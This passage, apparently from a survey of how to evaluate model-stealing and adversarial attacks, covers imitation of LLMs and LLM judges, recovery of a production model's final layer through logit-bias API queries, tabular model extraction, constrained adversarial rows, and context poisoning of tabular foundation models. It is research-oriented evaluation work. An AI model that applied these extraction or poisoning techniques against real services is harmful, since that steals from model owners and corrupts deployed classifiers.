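| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |

Only SODA's accuracy rose throughout, and the total gain of 0.58 points could be due to chance. Model Leeching's accuracy fell by more than five points. QEDKS kept the same similarity score over a hundredfold increase in queries, which suggests that the queries did not produce the score. With 10,000 queries, Model Leeching's answers were no more similar to the target's than a random English sentence would be.

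SeqKD's similarity score fell by more than half between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, while its accuracy barely changed. Increased repetition helps explain the drop, since the share of four-token sequences in the copy's answers that were repeats rose from 0.124 to 0.464. The accuracy tests mostly didn't detect this because five of the six are multiple choice, and the researchers scored those by which option the copy gave the highest probability, so it didn't have to write an answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether a copy is usable should therefore include tasks that require written answers, and should report the target's own repetition rate for comparison.

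Despite these declines, a real attacker need not stop at 1,000 queries, because someone with 10,000 answers can always train on 1,000 of them or keep an earlier version of the copy if a later one is worse. Liu and colleagues always kept the final version and did not tune the size and strength of the trainable part for each budget. This makes the comparison even-handed, but it measures a fixed training procedure rather than the best an attacker could do with the data. The benchmark also appears to report only one training run per attack and budget, so some of the swings could be due to chance.

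In Hasan's experiment, more queries made the Qwen substitute more similar to its target. Similarity was 0.788 before training, 0.834 after 500 queries and 0.863 after 4,000, so the first 500 queries produced more of the gain than the next 3,500. These scores were measured with one vector per answer and are not comparable with BERTScore. Choosing the prompts on which the two models disagreed most was no better than choosing at random within each category.

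### Does similarity measure copying or style?

A similarity score rises when a copy gives the target's answers, but also when it only adopts the target's tone, length and layout. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained openly available models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better. But tests of facts, coding and general knowledge showed little or no improvement over the same models before this training.

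Their results include both reference points, so the share of the gap closed is easy to calculate. In the first three rows below, the ChatGPT column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first. In the last two rows, it gives ChatGPT's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Measure | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
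| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Factual questions, after training on general conversations | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| Factual questions, after training on similar questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |

Training the imitation on general conversations closed most of its gap with ChatGPT in style but widened the gap in knowledge. In one example, both models explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation's was completely wrong. The pair would probably still have received a fairly high BERTScore, because both explanations used the same technical terms in the same arrangement.

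Model Leeching's copy in the 2026 benchmark shows the opposite pattern, with nearly the best accuracy and the lowest similarity. Together, the two results suggest that BERTScore mostly measures whether a copy writes like the target. That matters if the attacker wants to impersonate the target, but it can't establish that the copy has acquired the target's knowledge. The score may also leave out the ends of long answers. Liu and colleagues computed it with RoBERTa, which can process only 512 tokens at a time, and the usual BERTScore software discards the rest. The target's answers could run to 1,536 tokens.

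The 2023 finding that imitation transfers only style may not hold in other settings. Gudibande and colleagues started from models that had not learned to follow instructions, so there was a lot of style to gain, whereas a modern substitute such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already writes like a chatbot. They also trained only on finished answers, and acknowledged that an attacker might do better by using the target to give feedback on the substitute's own attempts. Chinese companies have allegedly trained models on far more data from Claude's outputs, much of it aimed at particular skills. Gudibande and colleagues' method is still useful because it tests knowledge and style separately and compares both with the substitute before imitation training.

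### Copying a single skill

The last row of the table shows that a narrow attack can succeed where a broad one fails. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 trivia questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on these closed 64% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model and 36% for the 7-billion-parameter model. For a narrow attack, the evaluator should measure the chosen skill first, then check a few others to see whether the substitute lost abilities during training.

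In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to copy language models' ability to judge other models' answers. Companies use such judges to compare models and to provide feedback for training them, so a copy would be valuable even if it could do nothing else. The targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main substitute models had 1 to 2 billion parameters.

A judge can score one answer from 1 to 10, choose the better of two, or rank several. Sun and colleagues asked the target only for scores and derived the comparisons and rankings from them. If three answers to a question get 8, 6 and 3, those three queries also give three comparisons and one ranking. They trained the substitute on the scores, comparisons and rankings, using 600 queries for GPT-5.4.

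Judgements have few possible values, so evaluators can go back to counting matches. On one of two datasets, the better of the two small copies gave the same score as GPT-5.4 on 38.3% of answers and came within one point on 59.1%. It chose the same winner in 77.1% of comparisons and ranked three answers in the same order in 63.5% of cases. The paper's headline scoring figure of 73.3% is for a different target, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and counts any score within one point as correct. Exact agreement in that experiment was 54.0%.

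Counting near misses as correct is reasonable for scores, but it can make a useless copy look good. Suppose a judge gives 10% of answers a 6, 20% a 7, 35% an 8, 25% a 9 and 10% a 10. A program that answers "8" every time would match the judge exactly on 35% of answers and come within one point on 80%. An evaluator should report how well such a program would do on the real data.

Sun and colleagues don't report how well the substitutes agreed with the targets before training. This omission matters most for the larger substitutes. On the same dataset, a copy with 32 billion parameters matched the target in about 90% of comparisons, while one with 1.7 billion matched it in 77%. The larger model may have learned more from the target's judgements, or it may have been a better judge to begin with. We would need its score before training to tell which.

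They also collected each target's judgements once and reused them, so we don't know how often a target would give the same answer to the same question twice. The closest figure they give is 88.7%, the average rate at which the targets' scores implied the same winner as their direct comparisons. That figure compares answers to two kinds of question, and a target might agree with itself more often when the question is the same. The 32-billion-parameter copy's result of about 90% also suggests that 88.7% is not an upper limit.

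### Recovering parameters

Some attacks recover part of the target model, and evaluators can measure their success by comparing the recovered numbers with the originals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

A language model first turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g. The final layer multiplies g by a matrix W to produce z = Wg, a list of logits with one for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

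The attack exploits this difference in size. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with hidden state (3, 1) produces the logits (3, 1, 4, 5), and one with hidden state (1, 2) produces (1, 2, 3, 0). A third prompt, with hidden state (4, 3), produces (4, 3, 7, 5), which is the sum of the first two lists. An attacker who keeps sending prompts will find that every further list of logits is a linear combination of the first two, and can conclude that h = 2.

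For a real model, the attacker puts the logits from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q. Since Q = WH, where H contains the hidden states, Q cannot have more than h independent columns. Rounding errors hide this limit, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which splits Q into independent components and gives the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the h-th component. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, the drop came within one position of the correct one. On GPT-2 Small, the attack returned 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

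The same decomposition gives the final layer W, but only in the form WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. No attack on the outputs can remove this uncertainty entirely, because different weights can produce the same outputs, as in the ReLU networks described earlier. An evaluator who has the real W can find the G that brings the two matrices closest together and measure the remaining error. This error was below 0.0007 for the OpenAI models, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix on the open models the researchers tested. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were exactly right and helped to verify the weights. An attacker without such help could check whether the logits for new prompts are combinations of the recovered columns.

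Commercial services didn't return logits, so the attack had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushes it into the top five. If yᵢ is its log probability there, and y_R is that of the token R that was originally the likeliest, then

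zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

because the conversion from logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. One query can handle four tokens this way, with R taking the fifth place. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that makes 8,000 queries per prompt and about 33 million for the whole matrix. Learning only the value of h takes far fewer, since the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

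| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack on ada took up to 20 million queries but cost only $4, because each query was just a few tokens long.

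The recovered layer is not a working copy of the model. In LLaMA 7B, it would be about 2% of the parameters, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, except that it revealed the width of a model whose size the company had kept secret. The attack therefore scores almost perfectly on recovery accuracy and close to zero on capability. By contrast, SeqKD's copy can solve mathematics problems but shares no known parameters with its target.

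Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested removing the bias setting, or refusing requests that combine it with log probabilities, since access to both made the attack ten times cheaper. Hiding the log probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers could still find a logit in about four queries by adjusting the biases and watching which token ranked first. The prices in the table apply to the API as it was in January 2024, so anyone repeating the attack should first check which of these settings the service still offers.

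## Measuring attacks on tabular predictors

Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of a language model. A lender's credit model may be small enough to recover completely with similar algebra, in which case an evaluator can compare the recovered parameters with the real ones. If the attacker has only trained an imitation, the main measure is still how well its predictions agree with the target's, but agreement can mislead on tabular data in ways that it doesn't on images.

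### Solving for a logistic regression

Three exact scores were enough to copy the lender's logistic regression. Services often round their scores, and rounding makes the recovery approximate. Suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5. The attacker sends three rows and converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Row | Score | Log-odds | Score rounded to two decimals | Log-odds |
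|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The log-odds for (0, 0) equal the intercept, and subtracting the intercept from the other two log-odds gives the weights. The attacker recovers the exact intercept of 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1 from unrounded scores, but gets an intercept of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98 from scores rounded to two decimals.

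These three parameters are all too small by nearly the same proportion, about 2%, so the line between "approve" and "decline" hardly moves and the copy gives almost the same labels as the target. For inputs between −1 and 1, the copy's probabilities are within about 0.6 percentage points of the target's. An evaluator should therefore say whether "recovered" refers to the parameters, the scores or the labels.

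Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to recover two-class logistic regressions. The copies matched the target's label on every row tested, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. Rounding the returned probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the same attack against models with more classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than training a copy on labels alone.

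This attack works even if the attacker doesn't know how the lender scales its columns. If the model divides income by 10,000 and then applies a weight of 2, the attacker finds a weight of 0.0002 per dollar. The evaluator has to convert both sets of weights to the same units before comparing them. Other preparation requires more queries. Amazon's service sorted numerical values into bins by default, so the researchers first had to find the bin edges by changing one value until the score changed. The attack took 278 queries on a model with only two columns.

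### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree puts each row through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, and all the rows in a leaf get the same answer and confidence value. The path-finding attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses that pair as an identifier for the leaf.

Suppose an applicant who rents and earns 50,000 gets "approve, 0.83". The attacker changes only the income, trying 0 and 100,000, and gets "decline, 0.91" and "approve, 0.97", so the tree must test income somewhere. By repeatedly halving the interval, the attacker finds that the answer changes at 40,000 and 60,000, using about ten queries to locate each threshold to within 100. The attacker then tries each housing category in turn. This gives the conditions for one leaf, along with rows that lead to other leaves. The attacker repeats the process from each new leaf until there are no new ones to find.

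The attack can miss a test if the leaves on either side of it have the same name. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of these misses on trees from BigML's public gallery. They compared each copy with its target on rows from the tree's dataset and on 10,000 uniform rows, in which every value is drawn at random from the column's range.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct names | Queries | Agreement on dataset rows | Agreement on uniform rows |
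|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% | 99.90% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 100.00% |

BigML also accepted rows with missing values. If a row lacks the value a tree tests next, the tree stops there and returns the answer for that point, so the attacker can map the tree from the top down. Doing so raised agreement on dataset rows to 100% for Steak Survey and 99.70% for Email Spam, and roughly halved the number of queries for Email Spam.

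### Testing the rest of the input space

For Steak Survey, agreement was six points lower on uniform rows than on dataset rows. The copy had missed branches that few dataset rows reach, so an evaluator who used only dataset rows would have overrated the copy. Oksuz and colleagues recommend also testing on uniform rows whenever an attacker claims to have recovered a model's full behaviour.

Uniform rows can also overstate how closely a copy matches its target. The Email Spam copy agreed with its target on all 10,000 uniform rows but disagreed on about one real email in eight. A likely reason is that most words are absent from most emails, while a uniform row contains a lot of nearly every word. Uniform rows would then land mostly in leaves that real emails seldom reach.

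Agreement on uniformly sampled rows estimates the share of the input space on which two models agree, not the share of customers. This estimate also depends on the ranges the evaluator picks. If income runs from 0 to 10 million, 98% of the rows will describe people who earn more than 200,000. Many rows will also be impossible, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment, and disagreement on those rows doesn't affect any real customer.

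A copy can agree with the target on every test row and still differ from it elsewhere. If 10,000 rows drawn uniformly at random reveal no disagreement, the two models could still disagree on up to about 0.03% of such rows (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In a decision tree, for example, a leaf behind 17 tests that each halve the remaining space occupies 1/131,072 of the space, so 10,000 uniform rows have only about a 7% chance of reaching it. An evaluator who has the target tree can avoid this problem by constructing a row for every leaf and reporting how many leaves the copy gets right.

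### Agreement on the rare class

If a bank's fraud model flags 1% of transfers, a copy that never flags anything matches it on 99% of them. The table compares that copy with a more useful one on 10,000 invented transfers, 100 of which the bank's model flags.

| | Never flags | Useful copy |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, where the target also flags | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Flags, where the target does not | 0 of 9,900 | 150 of 9,900 |
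| Overall fidelity | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Agreement on transfers the target flags | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on transfers the target passes | 100% | 98.5% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 89.2% |

Overall fidelity ranks the useless copy first, so the evaluator should report agreement for each class. It also helps to report what share of the transfers flagged by the copy the target also flags. Here that share is 80 of 230, or 35%, which matters to a fraudster who uses the copy to find out which transfers the bank would stop.

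Per-class figures need enough rows of the rare class. With 100 flagged transfers, a figure of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points. The evaluator can add more flagged transfers to the test set, as long as the overall figure still weights each class by its normal frequency. An attacker also has trouble getting enough flagged transfers, because the target would flag only about ten in 1,000 ordinary ones.

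Duplicate rows can also inflate agreement, as can a column that almost determines the label by itself. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, found that about 41% of the rows in N-BaIoT, a dataset of network traffic, were exact duplicates, and that a single column was enough to classify 98.88% of a sample correctly. They removed the duplicates and that column before their experiments. If they had kept the column, a copy could have scored well by learning one threshold.

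### Numerical predictions and rankings

Some tabular models predict a number, such as the interest rate to offer. Exact agreement is then too strict for most copies. The evaluator can report the average absolute difference between the copy and the target, in the target's own units, and how much of the variation in the target's answers the copy reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

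where f̄ is the target's average answer. Suppose the target offers four applicants 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, and the copy offers 9%, 10%, 11% and 15%. The average difference is 0.75 percentage points and R² is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. A copy that gave everyone the average rate would have an R² of zero. The largest differences deserve a line of their own, because an average can hide a branch that the copy got badly wrong.

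Regression trees are an exception to the rule about exact agreement. Their leaves usually predict different numbers, so an attacker using path-finding can easily tell them apart. Tramèr and colleagues copied two such trees perfectly, and rounding the confidence values made no difference because the prediction alone identified the leaf.

Other models are used mainly to rank people or transactions. A bank, for example, might investigate only the 100 transfers with the highest scores. If a copy's scores are all half the target's, it ranks transfers in the same order as the target but would never flag one at a cut-off of 0.5. Kendall's τ measures agreement on order. It is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the target ranks four transfers A, B, C, D and the copy ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of six pairs and τ is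 0.67. But they disagree about which transfer is most suspicious, so the evaluator should also report how much the two models' lists of transfers to investigate overlap.

### What an explanation adds

An attack that uses explanations may do well because of the explanations, or because it also has a better training method or more data. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies changed several of these at once. They recommend running the same attack with and without explanations, keeping prior knowledge and the query budget the same, and reporting the difference.

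Attacks that use counterfactual explanations need to be compared with ordinary queries twice, once at an equal number of requests and once at an equal number of labelled rows, because each counterfactual gives the attacker an extra labelled row. Suppose an attacker's copy reaches 93% fidelity after 1,000 requests with counterfactuals and 88% after 1,000 without them (both figures are invented). The first attacker had 2,000 labelled rows to train on. If 2,000 ordinary queries would have produced 92%, four of the five points gained came from the extra labels and only one came from what the counterfactuals show about the boundary.

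Counterfactual explanations can help an attacker copy a model. Suppose a lender declines an applicant who earns 20,000 and says that 32,000 would have been enough. A copy trained on those two rows might put the boundary halfway between them, at 26,000. DualCF, an attack by Wang and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, also asks for a counterfactual of the counterfactual. The service might return 31,999 and "decline", which shows that the boundary lies between 31,999 and 32,000.

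Counterfactuals can let an attacker recover some types of model exactly. The review describes an attack by Khouna and colleagues that reconstructs decision trees and random forests (models that combine many trees). In many settings it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The attack assumes that the service always returns the closest row, within the surrounding region, that would change the decision, which a real service may not do. Oksuz and colleagues also want researchers to report how many explanations each request returns, how precise they are, and how the results vary between records and types of model.

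### Why pixel distances fail on tables

When an attacker alters a photograph, the evaluator can limit how much each pixel changes, because all pixels use the same scale and nearly any small change gives another valid picture. In a loan application, however, the fields use different scales, and many small changes make the application invalid.

Units are one reason it is hard to combine changes in different columns into a single distance. Income would outweigh missed payments just because its numbers are larger. Dividing each change by its column's range helps, but one very rich applicant in the data can widen the income range so much that ordinary changes in income look tiny.

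Categorical features are harder to handle. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. An attack designed for images may change "renting" to 0.97 renting and 0.03 owning, which describes no real person. If the developer numbers the categories instead, the distance between renting and owning depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to them.

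*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) suggests Gower's distance as an alternative. Each numerical column is scored as the size of the change divided by the column's range, and each categorical column as 0 if the value is the same and 1 if it is different. The distance is the average of these scores. For an application with ten columns, switching from renting to owning and moving income by 1% of its range gives (1 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.101. This treats a mix of numerical and categorical columns more fairly, but a low score doesn't mean that anyone could submit the altered row.

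### Feasible rows

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, count an altered row as a success only if it also obeys the rules of its domain. In an evaluation, a row is feasible if:

- every column that the attacker cannot change has its original value
- every value is of the right type and within its permitted range
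- every rule that connects columns holds.

They turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it. For a rule that two quantities must be equal, a = b, the penalty is |a − b|. For a rule that a must not exceed b, it is the larger of 0 and a − b. A row passes if all its penalties are zero. For a set of loan applications, they listed 94 limits on values, 19 columns that the attacker could not change and 10 rules connecting columns. One of those rules fixes the monthly instalment I from the loan L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

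I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan application for 10,000 at 1% interest a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. The invented attack below changes the model's output from "decline" to "approve".

| Column | Original | Altered | Assumed range | Change as a share of range | Could the applicant submit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 40,000 | 42,000 | 0–200,000 | 0.010 | Only with proof of the higher income |
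| Monthly instalment | 332.14 | 300.00 | 0–1,500 | 0.021 | No; the loan terms fix it at 332.14 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.8 | 0–10 | 0.020 | No; a whole number from the credit file |
| Home: renting | 1 | 0.97 | 0–1 | 0.030 | No |
| Home: owning | 0 | 0.03 | 0–1 | 0.030 | No |

Four of the five changes are impossible, but an evaluator who checked only distance would count the attack as a success, because no value moves by more than 3% of its range and the straight-line distance is about 0.05. The applicant could reduce the instalment to 300 by borrowing about 9,032 instead of 10,000, but that is a different row, and the evaluator would have to query the model again to see whether the output is still "approve".

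Repairing rows after an attack often undoes it. Simonetto and colleagues first used PGD, a standard image attack that moves the input step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a nearby version of each row that obeyed the rules. The solver repaired every row of network traffic data but only 2.43% of the loan rows, and none of the repaired rows fooled the model. Next, the researchers built the rules into the attacks, in a version of PGD called C-PGD and a search method called MoEvA2.

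| Target | Attack | Fools the model | Fools the model with a feasible row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | PGD | 22.20% | 0% |
| Neural network, loans | C-PGD | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Neural network, loans | MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Neural network, network traffic | PGD | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network, network traffic | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest, loans | MoEvA2 | 61.84% | 41.51% |
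| Random forest, malware | MoEvA2 | 100% | 39.30% |

An evaluator can't estimate the last column from separate results for fooling the model and obeying the rules. For every original in the malware experiment, MoEvA2 found a row that fooled the random forest and a row that was feasible, but it found a single row that did both for only 39.30% of originals. An evaluator also can't apply a standard reduction to published success rates, because PGD's rate on network traffic fell from 100% to zero while MoEvA2's did not fall.

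A checker can apply only the rules on its list. An applicant whose stated income passes every check may still need a payslip to support it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds that in systems with human reviewers, such as one at a major bank, the reviewers may notice and stop a strange application even if it breaks no rule.

### TabAttackBench

He et al. compared five attacks on eleven datasets, eight of them purely numerical and three that include categorical data. The targets were a logistic regression, a simple neural network and two transformers, a more recent type of network. All five attacks are white-box, meaning they use the target's parameters, so the results suggest what a well-informed attacker could do.

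The benchmark reports the success rate along with four measures of how noticeable the changes are:

- proximity, the straight-line distance between the original and altered rows
- sparsity, the share of columns that changed (so a low score is better, despite the name)
- deviation, the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers
- sensitivity, the total change after dividing each column's change by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to columns that normally vary little.

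Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how columns vary together. Suppose two columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, because that combination is rare. The straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases.

FGSM, BIM and PGD, which limit the largest change to any column, fooled the models most consistently, but their altered rows were easy to detect. On Adult, the census dataset, nearly all of those rows were outliers. DeepFool and C&W, which look for the smallest total change, produced fewer outliers on Adult (20–46% and 14–34%, respectively), but C&W often failed to fool the model. He and colleagues conclude that DeepFool offers the best balance between fooling the model and avoiding detection.

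The single "imperceptibility score" behind that ranking can look good even when three of the four measures are bad. He and colleagues based it on the harmonic mean of the measures so that a poor result on any one of them would show, but low values are good here, and a harmonic mean is pulled towards the lowest value. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 is about 0.04. The ranking may well hold anyway, because on Adult DeepFool also beats FGSM, BIM and PGD on distance and outliers individually. Evaluators should still report the four measures separately.

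One-hot encoding distorts sparsity too. Adult has six numerical columns and eight categorical ones, and encoding turns the eight categorical columns into 99. An attack that changes only the six numerical columns alters 6% of the 105 encoded columns but 43% of the 14 original ones. The 43% figure is closer to what a loan officer would notice.

The benchmark doesn't test whether altered rows are feasible, but its figures allow a rough check. Switching a category changes two encoded columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, so a valid altered row in Adult can differ from the original in at most 16 of the 99 encoded columns. PGD changed about half of the 99, so a typical row it altered can't describe a real person, even if that row fooled the model.

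### A label-only attack with success rates above 95%

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only hard labels. It changes the most influential columns until the label flips, then searches between the last version of the row before the flip and the first version after it for a point near the boundary. It then moves columns back towards their original values as long as the label stays flipped. The attack succeeded on 95.37% to 100% of rows for every combination of model and dataset. Against TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, it succeeded on 96.84% of credit card applications.

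The paper says that the attack moves every edit to a valid value and obeys "business rules", but it doesn't list the rules for any of the five datasets. It also doesn't report how many altered rows passed a check or how far they moved. The attack changed the label 95% of the time, but without these figures, readers can't tell whether the rate is the same or much lower for rows that someone could submit.

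In two of the datasets, changing one value can make a row impossible or change its correct label. Each row of the noughts-and-crosses data is a finished board. Replacing one X with an O leaves a legal symbol in every square but produces a board that no game could reach, because X moves first and can never have fewer marks than O. The Balance-Scale data records the weight and distance on each side of a scale, and the model predicts which way it tips. A weight of 3 at distance 2 on the left outweighs a weight of 5 at distance 1 on the right. If the attacker cuts the left weight to 2, the scale tips right, and a model that changes its answer to match is correct. The paper's success criterion would still count this as a successful attack.

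The reported effort is also hard to interpret. Kazoom and colleagues give an average of 3 to 10 iterations per row but no query count. They choose columns by SHAP values, which can require many model runs to compute, and they don't say whether the iterations include those runs. One of their targets, a version of the language model RoBERTa without fine-tuning, classified only 22.49% of noughts-and-crosses boards correctly before the attack, so a 100% success rate against it means little.

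### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. A user gives the model labelled rows, called the context, and it predicts the label of a new row without further training. An attacker can build a substitute for a target model by using rows the target has labelled as the context. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) found that these substitutes sometimes produced stronger attacks on other models than conventional substitutes did.

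Djilani and colleagues also attacked the foundation models themselves, using altered rows that still satisfied the rules connecting columns. On loan applications, accuracy under attack was only 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust conventional model. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy because they cover only rows from one class. The attacker also had the model's weights and context, which an outsider would rarely have.

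In the 2026 experiments by Nassiri and colleagues, the attacker saw only the target model's probabilities. The targets were TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, a widely used model built from many decision trees. For each target, the researchers trained a small neural network on the target's probabilities, ran a simplified version of PGD on this substitute, and sent the altered rows to the target. The substitutes agreed with their targets on about 98–99% of unaltered rows.

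They then altered the same rows with random noise of the same maximum size and subtracted the noise's success rate from the attack's. On CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network traffic, the attack beat noise by 35.1 percentage points against TabICL at the smallest budget, but by only 0.6 points at the largest. An evaluator who reported only success rates would have missed this, because the attack's success rate was still high at the largest budget. On N-BaIoT, by contrast, the attack beat noise by 0.1 points at the smallest budget and 51.4 at the largest.

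Noise is a useful control, but it doesn't replace a feasibility check. Nassiri and colleagues withheld the model's internals from the attacker but let the attack change every column freely, and they acknowledge that the altered rows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. Djilani and colleagues enforced feasibility rules, but they gave the attacker the model's internals. Neither experiment shows how often an outsider who sees only scores could fool these models with a feasible row.

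The context is also a new target for attackers who can write to it. Nassiri and colleagues marked 10 of 2,000 context rows with an artificial pattern and labelled them harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified about 96% of malicious CIC-IDS2017 rows with the pattern as harmless, and TabICL did so for 99.7%. XGBoost misclassified none, but it had trained on clean rows, so this doesn't show that it resists poisoned data. An attacker who can plant rows has far more power than one who can only send queries, so the threat model should state whether the attacker can plant rows.

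Comparisons between foundation models and older ones should include accuracy before the attack, because the model that is more accurate under attack may also have lost more accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, with clean data and under eight kinds of interference. TabPFN had the higher average accuracy every time, including on clean data, where it scored 85.4% and XGBoost 82.8%. Under one kind of interference, TabPFN lost 4.4 points, falling to 81.0%, while XGBoost lost 3.2, falling to 79.6%.

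## Measuring attacks that change a model's answer

Altered photographs have no rules to obey like those for table rows, so a limit on the size of the change is usually enough.

### The protocol for images

The evaluator starts with images that the target model classifies correctly, because an image the model already gets wrong would count as a success before the attack began. Suya and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet images that all their target models classified correctly.

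The evaluator then sets a perturbation limit. A common limit for ImageNet is 16/255, which lets each colour value in a pixel rise or fall by at most 16 of its 255 steps. Other papers limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which allows a few large changes if the rest are small. Success rates under the two kinds of limit aren't comparable.

The goal also needs stating. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, such as "toaster" for a picture of a dog. For n starting pictures with true labels yᵢ, altered versions x′ᵢ and chosen labels tᵢ,

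untargeted success rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

targeted success rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ].

The success rate's denominator includes every starting picture, whereas transferability leaves out altered pictures that failed to fool the copy. If the attacker queries the target, the evaluator also reports the number of queries per picture and the cap on queries. *Back in Black* (2021) warns against comparing success rates between papers, because only some require a success to fall within a perturbation limit or a query budget.

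An attack's measured success rate can depend on whether the model classified the pictures correctly before the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 100 attacks, gives an example. I-FGSM's success rate was 17.7% against an ordinary network but 39.7% against one trained to resist attacks, while EMI-FGSM's was 64.3% against the first and 43.6% against the second. The resistant network probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the pictures without any attack, and the formula counts those errors as successes, which would explain why I-FGSM appears to do better against it. An evaluator can check this by running the unaltered pictures through the network first.

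Wang and colleagues also recommend saving altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them. Several studies test pictures with fractional pixel values, and rounding those values might undo the attack.

### How attackers find the altered picture

In a query-based attack, the attacker changes the picture, sends it to the target and uses the answer to choose the next change. If the target returns scores, the attacker can alter a patch of the picture and keep the change whenever the score for the correct class falls. Other attacks estimate the gradient by moving each value in the picture up and down in turn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one estimate takes 301,056 queries. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of these queries by searching only about 1,500 broad, smooth patterns.

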